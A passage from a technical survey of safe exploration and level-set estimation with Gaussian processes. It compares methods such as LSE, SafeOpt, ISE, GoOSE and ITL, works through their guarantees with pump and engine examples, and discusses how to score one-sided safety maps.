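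LSE tests B. A learner that always tests the widest interval would choose C, although C is probably below the threshold anyway.

The bound on the number of tests takes only a few steps. An input's ambiguity is at most half the width of its interval, and so at most $\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, where $\beta_t$ is the multiplier of the standard deviation. The squared standard deviations at the tested inputs add up to at most $C_1\gamma_T/4$ over $T$ tests, with $C_1$ and $\gamma_T$ as in SafeOpt's theorem. Since the largest ambiguity never increases, it must be below $\epsilon$ once the average is. LSE therefore stops after at most $T$ tests, where $T$ is the smallest number with

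$$\frac{T}{\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1}{4\epsilon^2}, \qquad \beta_t^2 = 2\log\frac{|D|\,\pi^2t^2}{6\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, any input that the finished map misclassifies has a value within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. This guarantee assumes that $f$ is drawn from a Gaussian process with a known kernel.

The number of inputs appears in LSE's bound only inside a logarithm. With the figures from the SafeOpt example (noise variance 0.1, $\beta_T = 4$, $\gamma_T = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$), the bound is about 6,700 tests, compared with 2.7 million in the published bound for SafeOpt on the finer grid. LSE can test any input without waiting for a safe set to grow. The tighter count suggested for SafeOpt is only four times LSE's bound.

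For the lake experiment, Gotovos and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 2,024 chlorophyll measurements that an autonomous boat had taken in a vertical plane through Lake Zurich. They drew a complete field of 10,000 points from it and set the threshold at 1.3 fluorescence units. LSE did about as well as straddle, an older rule of thumb that selects tests in nearly the same way but has no guarantee. Both clearly outperformed a learner that always tested the most uncertain point. Reaching the same high accuracy took more than six times as much travel when the boat planned one measurement at a time instead of 30. Since the field itself came from a Gaussian process, the experiment doesn't show how well LSE works on a lake that doesn't fit the model.

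*Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) extends LSE to tests with different costs and noise levels, and *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) adapts it to functions of many variables. Like LSE, both methods let the learner test anywhere.

### Why safe tests can't prove that an input is unsafe

Suppose inputs with values below $h$ are unsafe and the learner may test only the others. LSE would frequently break this rule, because it tests the most ambiguous inputs, and these are often as likely to be below the threshold as above it.

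Let the learner know a Lipschitz constant $L$ and nothing else about $f$, and let its measurements be exact. A test at a safe input $s$ then limits the value at any untested input $x$ on both sides:

$$f(s) - L\,d(s,x) \ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ f(s) + L\,d(s,x).$$

The learner uses the left side to certify inputs as safe. But the right side can never fall below $h$, because $f(s)$ is at least $h$ and the distance term only adds to it, so the learner cannot use this bound to prove from a safe test that $x$ is unsafe.

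No cleverer use of the data would help either. Let $S$ be the set of all safe inputs, and define a second function

$$g(x) = \min_{s \in S}\left(f(s) + L\,d(s,x)\right).$$

This function equals $f$ at every safe input, has the same Lipschitz constant, and is never below $h$. Under $g$ nothing is unsafe, yet every safe test has the same result under $g$ as under $f$. With noisy measurements, the readings have the same distribution. If the learner may wrongly call an input unsafe with probability at most $\delta$, this limit applies under $g$, where the call is always wrong. The learner then makes the call with probability at most $\delta$ under $f$ too, even for an input far below the threshold. (If the learner may also make an unsafe test with probability $\delta$, the limit rises to $2\delta$.)

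An engineer who tests only safe speeds can therefore never establish that the pump has a dangerous speed, but a single test at an unsafe speed could. Suppose vibration changes by at most 1 millimetre per second for each 100 rpm. If a run at 2,000 rpm shows an average of 13 millimetres per second against the limit of 10, then every speed between 1,700 and 2,300 rpm is unsafe. SAFEBAI-MONOTONIC exceeded the toxicity limit because it also needed unsafe tests to establish which doses were unsafe.

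An inner approximation of the safe region contains only safe inputs, while an outer approximation contains every safe input and possibly some unsafe ones. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) calls these the pessimistic and the optimistic set. A learner that may test both sides of the threshold can narrow the gap between them to a thin band. If it has only safe tests and a Lipschitz constant, the inner approximation is the certified safe set, and the outer one remains the whole range of inputs. The edge of the final map therefore marks the limit of what the learner could certify as safe, which may be well short of the true threshold.

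The missing outer boundary matters if the map will be used for another task. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2023) uses LSE's classes to search for the best feasible input, and drops every input that the data show to be infeasible. A safe learner that knows only a Lipschitz constant could never drop an input on these grounds.

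### Structure that reaches past the threshold

More structure can restore the outer boundary. Suppose the engineer knows that vibration is a linear function of speed, and tests only 1,000 and 1,500 rpm. The average margins below the limit are 6 and 4 millimetres per second, each with an error of at most 0.2. The straight line through these averages reaches zero at 2,500 rpm. At a speed $x$ half-thousands of rpm above 1,000, with $x \ge 1$, the true margin lies within

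$$6 - 2x \ \pm\ 0.2\,(2x-1).$$

The lower end stays positive up to about 2,290 rpm, and the upper end is negative from about 2,810 rpm up. On the engineer's list of settings, speeds up to 2,200 are therefore safe, those from 2,900 up are unsafe, and those in between are undecided. Four times as many tests would halve the error and leave only 2,400, 2,500 and 2,600 undecided. The engineer would then have shown that 2,700 rpm is unsafe without running the pump above 1,500.

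This works only in directions that the safe tests cover. If the vibration also depends on the inlet pressure, and the pressure was the same in every test, the data can't show the effect of a higher pressure. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) proves the general rule that permitted tests can determine a linear function's value at a feature vector only if that vector is a weighted sum of the tests' feature vectors.

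A Gaussian process can also give information about settings past the threshold, though usually only those close to it. For example, suppose four settings lie in a row and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2\lambda^2}$, with the length scale $\lambda$ chosen so that the kernel value is 0.9 for neighbours and therefore 0.66 for settings two steps apart. The threshold and the prior mean are both zero. Settings 1 and 2 form the seed set, and their exact measurements are 1 and 0.1. The formulas from the first section then give setting 3 a mean of $-0.65$ and a standard deviation of 0.26.

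How far the true value can be from this mean depends on the RKHS norm bound $B$. For exact measurements,

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \ \le\ \sqrt{B^2 - \|\mu\|_k^2}\ \ \sigma(x),$$

where $\|\mu\|_k^2$ is the squared norm of the posterior mean, here 4.37. With $B = 2.9$ the square root is about 2, and the value at setting 3 lies between $-1.16$ and $-0.13$. Two safe measurements have proved that setting 3 is unsafe. The function fell by 0.9 in one step, and to stay above zero it would have to level off more abruptly than the norm bound permits. A Lipschitz constant puts no limit on such bends.

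With $B = 4$, the upper end at setting 3 rises to 0.22, which no longer proves that setting 3 is unsafe. Even with $B = 2.9$, the upper end at setting 4 is 0.29, so the function may be safe again there. The outer boundary is therefore a narrow strip just past the threshold, and the engineer can draw it only by trusting both the kernel and the norm bound.

A Gaussian process can also classify distant inputs as unsafe on the much weaker basis of its prior alone. If the threshold is 2.5 prior standard deviations above the prior mean and the multiplier is 2, the model classifies every input as below the threshold before the first measurement. An engineer who reads the map should know which of its unsafe areas are based on data.

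### What a safe learner can deliver

Without such structure, the learner can't be asked for the whole level set. It can be asked for the part that is reachable at accuracy $\epsilon$. Its map $\hat S$ should satisfy

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)\ \subseteq\ \hat S\ \subseteq\ \{x : f(x) \ge h\}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Everything on the map is then safe, and nothing that careful measurement could have certified is missing. The theorem for StageOpt's first stage promises exactly this.

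The reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon$ is harder to define when the learner certifies inputs using the Gaussian process instead of a Lipschitz constant, because the inputs it can certify then depend on its readings. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) therefore require instead that the posterior variance be at most $\epsilon$ at every certified input. They proved that their algorithm achieves this within a limited number of tests once the certified set has stopped growing. The learner then knows the function well on the certified set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how much of the safe region that set covers. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) returns to a reachable set, defined as the inputs that the learner could certify under every well-behaved Gaussian process.

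The same limit appears in a problem where nothing is dangerous. In *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026) want a generative model of molecules to produce valid designs unlike those in its training data. A program checks each design and returns yes or no, but it can check only designs the model can already generate. A design counts as valid if its probability of a yes is high enough. Lee and colleagues analyse their method as an expansion towards the designs that repeated steps can reach, with each step following SafeOpt's rule but using this probability in place of the safety value.

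### Scoring a one-sided map

Gotovos and colleagues evaluated their maps with the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inputs marked as above the threshold that are above it) and recall (the share of inputs above the threshold that the map marks). The F1-score weights the two kinds of error equally, which makes it a poor measure for a safety map.

Suppose that 14 of the pump's 21 speeds are safe: 1,000 to 1,600 rpm and 2,200 to 2,800 rpm. A careful learner that starts at 1,000 rpm certifies five of the six safe speeds it can reach. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 36%, and its F1-score is 0.53. A map that marks all 21 speeds as safe has a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1-score of 0.80, although seven of those speeds would ruin the bearing.

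A better method is to check first that the map contains no unsafe input, and then to report how much of the safe region it covers. Coverage depends on whether it is measured against all safe speeds or only those the learner could safely reach. The careful learner found 36% of all safe speeds but 83% of the reachable ones. An engineer can use the first figure to see how much of the machine's range remains unused. The second is a fairer measure of the algorithm, because no safe learner could have found the speeds beyond the resonance.

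*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) reports how much of the whole safe set its method recovered. In a simulation with 100 exact observations of a moving system, its inner approximations recovered between 68.3% and 78.8% of the safe states, depending on the permitted risk of error. A method without the Gaussian process recovered 51.3%. Calculating these percentages requires knowing the true safe set, which is possible only in a simulation. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) instead reports that its certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds without a violation. An operator can measure growth on a real plant, but the percentage can easily be large if the initial set is tiny.

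### One-sided errors are not one-sided tests

Some level-set methods treat the two kinds of error differently but still allow sampling on both sides of the threshold. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (2016) limits the risk of including an input that doesn't belong in the set, then tries to leave out as few that do as possible. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) look for the largest region that exceeds the threshold with high probability. Both methods produce inner approximations, as a safe learner does. They suit an engineer with a simulator, who needs a reliable map and can tolerate simulated failures.

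Among recent methods with free testing, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, offer a particularly simple guarantee. They add a class for inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of the threshold, which are not worth the effort of deciding. For each input, the Gaussian process gives the probability that the value is above the threshold, the probability that it is below, and the probability that it is outside this margin. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest of the three. The algorithm tests the input with the largest $r(x)$, and the probability that the whole map is correct is at least

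$$1 - \sum_{x} r(x).$$

The user can stop once this probability reaches, say, 95%. The F1-score is then at least $2|\hat H|/(2|\hat H| + |\hat U|)$ with the same probability, where $\hat H$ contains the inputs marked as above the threshold and $\hat U$ contains those in the margin. With 50 inputs in $\hat H$ and 10 in $\hat U$, this lower bound is 0.91. All these probabilities assume that the Gaussian process is the right model.

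A safe learner couldn't use this stopping rule unchanged. An input beyond an unsafe valley may be too far from any safe test for the data to affect its prediction. If the prior mean there is at the threshold, the function's value is equally likely to be above or below it, so with a narrow margin $r(x)$ is 0.5. This one input keeps the guaranteed probability at 50% or less however long the learner continues. The sum would have to leave out inputs that the learner can't reach.

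Even when the learner may test any condition, reliable labels can still be limited to one side of the threshold. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the conditions under which some controller could keep a system safe. A safe run proves that such a controller exists, but a failure may only mean that the current controller is poor. The goal is therefore a classifier that never marks an infeasible condition as feasible.

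### Recent guarantees for maps made from safe tests

*A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (Qureshi, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that maps radiation or fire and must avoid places where the intensity exceeds a limit. The method certifies a location as safe when the upper end of the confidence interval at the nearest grid point, plus a Lipschitz allowance for the distance to that point, is within the limit. With high probability, the certified set lies inside the safe region at all times.

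They also proved that the set eventually includes every grid point that is safe by more than a fixed margin, assuming that the width of the interval shrinks to zero at each of these points. The width shrinks to zero wherever the robot can measure repeatedly, provided that the multiplier grows slowly, but this is not guaranteed in a safe pocket surrounded by radiation. The theorem therefore assumes the coverage that a result about safe exploration would need to prove.

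The theorem also doesn't describe the robot's actual tests. The robot starts with a list of planned measurements, looks for circular danger zones in its current map, and moves planned measurements out of them, so it may visit places it hasn't certified. In a simulation with two sources, some early measurements fell inside the danger zones, which Qureshi and colleagues attribute to the lack of data at that point. A seed set would have addressed this problem. The search also considered only circles with a radius of at most 0.15, while the formula for the simulated field gives each danger zone a radius of about 0.17, so no single circle could cover a whole zone.

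*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) replaces the seed set with passive observation. The system is a 5G mobile network, and a configuration is safe if the network meets its service requirements with at least a given probability. The learner first observes the network in normal operation and infers an initial safe region from these data and a known causal diagram with 220 variables and 367 links. It then changes settings to enlarge the region. On a testbed, it needed up to ten times fewer samples than methods that ignore the causal structure.

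Hammar and colleagues proved that, with a probability fixed in advance, the learned region meets the service requirements. Under the usual regularity assumptions, it also grows to cover all the safe configurations as data accumulate. A Lipschitz constant and strictly safe tests alone couldn't guarantee this convergence, because an unsafe valley might cut off part of the safe region, so the result must depend on stronger assumptions or on some unsafe tests. They say they aim to keep the risk of violations low, which is weaker than banning them, and note that an operator can make the changes in a testbed or a digital copy of the network, where no customer loses service. There the learner could test both sides of the threshold and map the unsafe region too.

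## Choosing the measurements that tell most about safety

SafeOpt and StageOpt test whichever candidate has the widest confidence interval, meaning the one the learner is least certain about. All the candidates are already certified as safe, but the learner needs to find out whether inputs it is not yet allowed to test are safe too. The width of a candidate's interval is only a rough guide to how much testing it would help with that, and several later methods choose their tests more directly.

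### Measuring doubt about a yes-or-no question

Whether an input $z$ is safe is a yes-or-no question. Bottero and colleagues measure the learner's doubt about the answer by its entropy. If $p$ is the probability, according to the Gaussian process, that $z$ is unsafe, the entropy in bits is

$$H(z) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It equals 1 if both answers are equally likely and is close to 0 if one of them is practically certain. The mutual information between a measurement $y$ at $x$ and the safety of $z$ is the amount by which the learner can expect this entropy to fall:

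$$I(x;z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(z \mid y)\big].$$

The expectation is over all readings possible at $x$ under the model. The algorithm, ISE ("information-theoretic safe exploration"), searches all pairs of a certified $x$ and any other input $z$, then tests the $x$ from the pair with the most information.

The expectation has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell curve that closely follows it. If the estimate at $z$ is $m$ standard deviations from the threshold, then

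$$H(z) \approx e^{-cm^2}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\pi\ln 2} \approx 0.459.$$

At $m = 1.6$, for example, the exact entropy is 0.306 and the approximation gives 0.309. The estimate at $z$ depends linearly on the reading at $x$, and the possible readings follow a bell curve too, so the average now has an exact solution:

$$I(x;z) \approx e^{-cm^2} - \sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-br^2}}\ \exp\left(-\frac{cm^2}{1-br^2}\right), \qquad r^2 = \rho^2\,\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

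with $b = 1-2c \approx 0.082$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation, given the data so far, between the safety values at $x$ and $z$, and $r$ is the correlation between the noisy reading at $x$ and the value at $z$. A wide interval at $x$ helps only to the extent that it raises $r$.

### When the widest interval misleads

Suppose the engineer has certified pump settings A, B and C, but not D. The estimated safety value at D is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a multiplier of 2, the lower end of its interval is −0.2, which is slightly too low to certify D. Readings at B are much noisier than at A or C.

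| Certified setting | Standard deviation of its safety value | Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with D | Information about D's safety, in bits | Chance that one test certifies D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 29% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.099 | 61% |

A learner that always tests the most uncertain certified setting would choose A, which is almost unrelated to D. SafeOpt can avoid A because it considers only possible maximizers and expanders. But if B and C are both possible expanders, SafeOpt chooses B, which has the wider interval, while ISE chooses C. The engineer would need about eleven tests of B to learn as much about D as from one test of C.

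If the readings at B were only as noisy as those at C, B would be the better test and both rules would choose it. ISE should therefore have the largest advantage where the noise varies between inputs, or where some uncertain inputs have little connection with the inputs whose safety is in doubt.

### No Lipschitz constant and no grid

ISE uses the kernel to get a correlation between any two inputs, so it needs neither the Lipschitz constant nor the finite list of inputs that SafeOpt uses. The formula for the information is smooth, so a computer can search for its maximum by gradient ascent from several starting points. To certify an input, ISE requires only that the lower end of that input's own interval be above the threshold, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with the quadrotor.

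The search covers $x$ and $z$ together, which doubles the number of dimensions, and it may end at a local maximum. For problems with many inputs, Bottero and colleagues restrict each search to randomly chosen lines. The safety guarantee still depends on the kernel and the RKHS norm bound, so ISE leaves the user with one less number to guess, but they still have to guess the one that controls $\beta_t$. In their experiments, Bottero and colleagues set the multiplier to 2, which they say protects each test separately rather than the whole run.

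### A reachable set without distances

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* defines the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant, by considering every set of data the learner might have collected. A Gaussian process is well behaved if its confidence intervals contain the true function at all inputs and all times. One step from a set $S$ reaches the inputs that every well-behaved process with uncertainty at most $\epsilon$ on $S$ would certify as safe. Repeating this step from the seed gives the reachable set.

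The theorem holds for a finite number of inputs, although the algorithm doesn't need a grid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified set contains the whole reachable set after $N_S N_\epsilon$ tests, where $N_S$ is the number of safe inputs and $N_\epsilon$ is the number of tests allowed per stage of expansion.

The second number grows roughly as $e^{cM^2/v}$, where $M$ is the largest estimated safety value on the certified set and $v$ is the variance that the learner has to reach. With $M=1$, $v=0.01$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives more than $10^{21}$ tests. SafeOpt's bound grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from its other factors. ISE's bound is so large because the proof relies on information about safety to reduce the uncertainty, and another test of an input ten standard deviations above the threshold yields hardly any, since that input is almost certainly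 safe. The theorem shows that ISE doesn't get stuck, but its bound is too loose to usefully predict how long a run will take.

The same paper extends ISE to optimization with an algorithm called ISE-BO. For each certified input, ISE-BO computes how much information a test would give about the safety of some other input and how much it would give about the highest reward in the certified set. It tests the input for which the larger of these two amounts is greatest. Changing the units of reward or safety leaves both amounts unchanged, if the model and the noise are rescaled accordingly, so ISE-BO avoids comparing quantities in different units. The two amounts still have different limits, because the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, while the information about a continuous quantity such as the highest reward is unbounded.

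### How much the sharper rule saved

In their 2022 experiments, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 constraint functions of two inputs from a Gaussian process and ran 100 tests on each. ISE expanded the certified set at least as fast as the first stage of StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. It only matched Berkenkamp and colleagues' heuristic, which counts an input as an expander if a reading at the upper end of its interval would enlarge the certified set. The algorithms had similar rates of unsafe tests, between 0.01% and 0.05%.

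StageOpt is very sensitive to the Lipschitz constant, as the function $f(x) = e^{-x} + 0.05$ shows. The function rises steeply away from the threshold on the left and falls slowly towards it on the right. If the constant is too small, nearly every certified input counts as an expander, and StageOpt wastes tests on the left, where inputs are clearly safe. If the constant is too large, StageOpt soon runs out of expanders on the right and stops expanding the safe set.

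On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with three controller settings to explore, ISE and StageOpt were about equally fast over 100 runs. But 5.5% of ISE's tests and 5.0% of StageOpt's were unsafe. That is about a hundred times the rate on the random functions, which, unlike the cart, came from the same kind of model that the algorithms used.

ISE clearly outperformed the StageOpt rules in the experiment with uneven noise. The experiment had nine or ten inputs, and the noise variance was ten times as high in one half of the space as in the other. Over 70 runs, ISE certified regions further from the seed and found better values there. The StageOpt rules, which ignore the noise level, kept testing both halves and stayed closer to the seed.

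The results for ISE-BO follow the same pattern. On 50 random functions with 100 tests each, it did about as well as SafeOpt, whether reward and safety were the same function or two independent ones. The two methods also performed similarly when tuning the controller of a simulated rotating pendulum. ISE-BO did better on problems in four and six dimensions with uneven noise, and on a function that stays just above the threshold for a long stretch before rising to its maximum. SafeOpt got past that stretch quickly only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant.

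The paper reports violation rates on the random functions of 0.001 for both ISE-BO and SafeOpt, and 0.379 for an algorithm without safety constraints. It labels these figures as percentages, but they must be fractions, because even one unsafe test among 5,000 would be 0.02%, which is more than 0.001%. About 0.1% of the tests were therefore unsafe for ISE-BO and SafeOpt, and about 38% for the algorithm without safety constraints.

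A version of ISE-BO that used only the information about the highest reward matched the full method when reward and safety were the same function. It did very poorly when they were independent because, like SAFE-UCB, it takes few measurements at the edge of the certified set once the highest reward is unlikely to lie there.

### GoOSE: expanding only on request

ISE still expands in every direction where safety is in doubt. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) argue in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that most of this expansion is unnecessary if the learner has a goal. Their method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on to any algorithm that pursues the goal by proposing inputs without regard to safety, such as GP-UCB. The learner tests a proposed input if it is already certified safe. Otherwise, GoOSE measures safety at certified inputs until it can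 either certify the proposal or drop it, in which case the other algorithm proposes another.

GoOSE doesn't have to prove the proposal unsafe, which safe tests and a Lipschitz constant can never do. It keeps an optimistic set of the inputs that the learner might still be able to certify, which it builds by repeating the step

$$\{x : u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \epsilon \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } z \text{ in the set}\}.$$

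This is the rule for certifying inputs, except that it uses the upper end $u_t$ instead of the lower end and subtracts an allowance for measurement error. GoOSE can drop any input outside the optimistic set, even a safe one, because no learner with accuracy $\epsilon$ could certify it.

GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal, for instance by the length of the shortest route through them. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a single measurement could certify, then looks at the inputs whose measurement could certify them and measures the one with the widest interval. This limits the choice to a few inputs that could help reach the proposal. If all the ranks are equal, GoOSE becomes an earlier method that explores the whole reachable set.

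The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues holds for any ranking. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all tests are safe, and the number of safety measurements has a bound of the same form as SafeOpt's, including the factor for the size of the reachable set. After at most that many measurements, every input in the optimistic set is certified safe and GoOSE no longer intervenes. The proposing algorithm then behaves as if it had known the safe inputs from the start, and it keeps its original guarantees. GoOSE saves measurements only when the proposals stay away from much of the edge, so in the worst case it is no faster than full exploration.

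Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, using GP-UCB to make the proposals, against SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one input and 10 of two, in runs of about 30 and 50 tests. They don't report the number of unsafe tests, but say that their multiplier of 3 ensures safety in practice. GoOSE had the lowest average loss of reward in both cases, and its lead was larger with two inputs, where the edge is longer and more of it is irrelevant. But the average includes the loss from every test near the edge, so StageOpt scores worse for its entire first stage even if its final answer is just as good. These results therefore don't show which algorithm is best for pure exploration.

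Their other experiments suit this question better because they count the measurements needed to reach a goal. Using real terrain data from 16 sites, a simulated Mars rover had to find a route between two points without crossing slopes that were too steep. Over 64 such tasks, GoOSE needed 30% of the samples that the method without a goal needed to find its first route. On 800 artificial maps, it needed about 40%.

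The saving depends on sensible proposals. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transductive Active Learning* that GP-UCB may at first propose a distant input because nobody has tested anything near it. GoOSE may then measure safety at every certified input to accuracy $\epsilon$ before dropping a poor proposal. In their experiments, GoOSE did poorly on two of the three tasks.

### Learning about targets out of reach

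Hübotter and colleagues consider a more general problem, in which the learner may test only inputs in a set $S$ but the goal is to learn the function on a target set $A$, which may lie partly or wholly outside $S$. Their first rule, ITL, chooses the test that gives the most information about all the values on $A$ together. Their second, VTL, chooses the test that leaves the smallest total variance on $A$. If D is the only target in the pump example, both rules choose C, as ISE does, because testing C would reduce the variance at D from 0.25 to 0.12, while testing B would reduce it only to 0.21.

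Even unlimited testing inside $S$ leaves some uncertainty about a target outside it. Hübotter and colleagues call this the irreducible uncertainty, $\eta_S^2(x)$, and define it as the variance that would remain at $x$ if the learner knew the function exactly on all of $S$. They proved that the variance after $n$ tests satisfies

$$\sigma_n^2(x) \ \le\ \eta_S^2(x) + C\,\frac{\gamma_{A,S}(n)}{\sqrt n}$$

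for every target $x$. Here $C$ is a constant and $\gamma_{A,S}(n)$ is the most information that $n$ tests in $S$ could give about $A$. A smaller target set has a smaller $\gamma_{A,S}(n)$, which is the formal reason for aiming at specific targets. The theorem assumes that tests have diminishing returns, meaning that one test never makes another more informative. This is exactly true if every input the learner may test is also a target. In a safe search that is usually not the case, and the assumption then holds only approximately.

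The irreducible uncertainty also determines which inputs a safe learner can reach. An input joins the reachable set if its true safety value is at least $\beta(\eta_S(x)+\epsilon)$. In the previous section's example of four settings in a row, exact knowledge of settings 1 and 2 leaves a standard deviation of 0.26 at setting 3 and 0.59 at setting 4. With $\beta = 2$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, setting 3 is reachable if its value is at least 0.51, while setting 4 needs a value of at least 1.19. But if setting 3 joins the set, the irreducible standard deviation at setting 4 falls to 0.17, and setting 4 then needs a value of only 0.35.

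For safe optimization, $S$ is the certified set. The targets are all inputs, certified or not, that might be safe and might be better than the best certified one. Suppose the learner knows a certified input with a reward of at least 1.8. An uncertified input with a reward between 0.5 and 1.5 is not a target, so ITL does not try to certify it. SafeOpt would still try, because it expands the certified set without regard to reward. An uncertified input with a reward between 0.9 and 2.6 remains a target until the learner has certified it or ruled it out.

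This works only if the learner already knows that a direction is poor. The reward is highly uncertain far from any tested input, so the targets tend to surround the whole certified set. Hübotter and colleagues found that ITL with this target set expands fairly evenly in all directions, much as SafeOpt does. They also tried weighting each target by its probability of being the best safe input. This concentrated the tests in promising regions and was faster on an easy problem, but slower on problems where the main difficulty was expanding the certified set.

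Their guarantee for safe optimization is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every test is safe and the answer eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the best reachable reward. It applies to continuous sets of inputs under further conditions, but it doesn't specify how many tests are needed.

### Tests against SafeOpt and ISE

Hübotter and colleagues tested each algorithm on three simulated problems and measured how far its current answer fell short of the best one. The first problem had one input, and the difficulty was expanding the safe region far enough to find the maximum. The second had two inputs and a round safe region, pictured as an island with the best view on one side. In the third, the learner tuned four settings of a quadcopter's controller while keeping it at least half a metre above the ground. They repeated the first two problems 10 times and the third 25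 times.

ITL and VTL matched or beat every rival, including ISE-BO, on all three problems. SafeOpt was slower on the first and third, even when given the true Lipschitz constants, because a single constant has to cover the steepest part of the function and so makes the learner too cautious everywhere else. ISE fell behind on the island because it kept exploring the shore regardless of the view.

ITL and VTL never violated the constraint in the 25 quadcopter runs. An algorithm that models the constraint but doesn't enforce it during testing violated it an average of 1.6 times in its first 50 tests. The quadcopter runs used a multiplier of 10, compared with 2 or 3 in the other papers, which makes the safety less surprising but the speed more impressive.

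In another experiment, ITL found a safe region beyond an unsafe barrier, which SafeOpt can't do from one side. The function was a wave with three safe peaks, and the learner knew parts of two of them at the start. Its kernel encoded the wave's repeating shape, so measurements on the known peaks also gave information about the third. SafeOpt hadn't found the third peak after 100 tests. An engineer could use ITL this way only with good reason to believe that the pattern repeats, because otherwise the learner may classify an unsafe input as safe.

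### What later work has kept

Since 2025, several papers on safe Bayesian optimization have kept SafeOpt's way of choosing tests while improving other parts of the method. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of noise and retains the sets of possible maximizers and expanders. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also retains these sets but changes how the learner computes its uncertainty. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes a wireless network, still tests the most uncertain input in the two sets. The ties between ISE and SafeOpt under even noise suggest that keeping SafeOpt's way of choosing tests may sacrifice little.

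The goal-directed approach has continued mainly in research on agents that move through an environment. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set, as GoOSE does, to explore towards a goal when the outcome of each move is uncertain. It replaces the Lipschitz rule with the Gaussian process's confidence bounds. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines reward, exploration within the safe set and expansion of that set in a single objective for reinforcement learning, with adjustable weights on the last two. Its algorithm, SOOPER, provably loses less and less reward per episode on average, but this doesn't establish how many episodes it needs to identify the best safe policy.

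## Learning a model of an engine without damaging it

An engine's control software has to handle every speed and load that a driver may demand, so the engineer who writes it needs a model of the engine's response at all safe settings rather than a single best setting. The learner must still avoid measurements that would damage the engine, and it doesn't know in advance which ones would.

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, where the number of measurements is limited. One Gaussian process predicts the response. A second, a classifier, separates safe settings from unsafe ones. Among the settings that count as safe, the learner tests the one whose response has the highest entropy. For a bell-curve prediction with standard deviation $\sigma(x)$,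 the entropy is

$$\tfrac12\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(x)\right),$$

so the rule amounts to testing where the prediction is least certain.

This is simpler than SafeOpt, because the learner doesn't have to work out which tests could enlarge the safe set. The set usually grows anyway. Uncertainty tends to be greatest far from the existing data, so the learner picks tests at the edge of the region it may test, where they are also most likely to turn out unsafe.

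Schreiter and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tried the method on an inverted pendulum, where the learner explores control policies for holding it upright.

### One safe test and a hundred safe tests

A bound on failure over a whole run can start from the risk of a single test. Suppose the learner accepts a test only if it is unsafe with probability at most $\alpha$. The chance that at least one of $N$ tests is unsafe is then at most the sum of the separate chances, $N\alpha$. To keep the risk for the whole run below $\delta$, the learner can set

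$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{N}.$$

Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) prove their safety theorem this way in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper. Adding up the chances doesn't require the tests to be independent.

In practice, researchers often fix the risk per test instead. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, accept a test if the predicted safety value is at least two standard deviations above the limit, which gives a 97.7% chance of safety. If 100 independent tests each had exactly this chance, the probability that all of them were safe would be

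$$0.977^{100} \approx 0.10.$$

On average, 2.3 of the 100 tests would be unsafe. The next table compares this rule with one that keeps the risk for the whole run at 5%.

| Tests in the run | Chance that all are safe, at 97.7% each | Risk per test that keeps the run's risk at 5% | Standard deviations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 3.3 |
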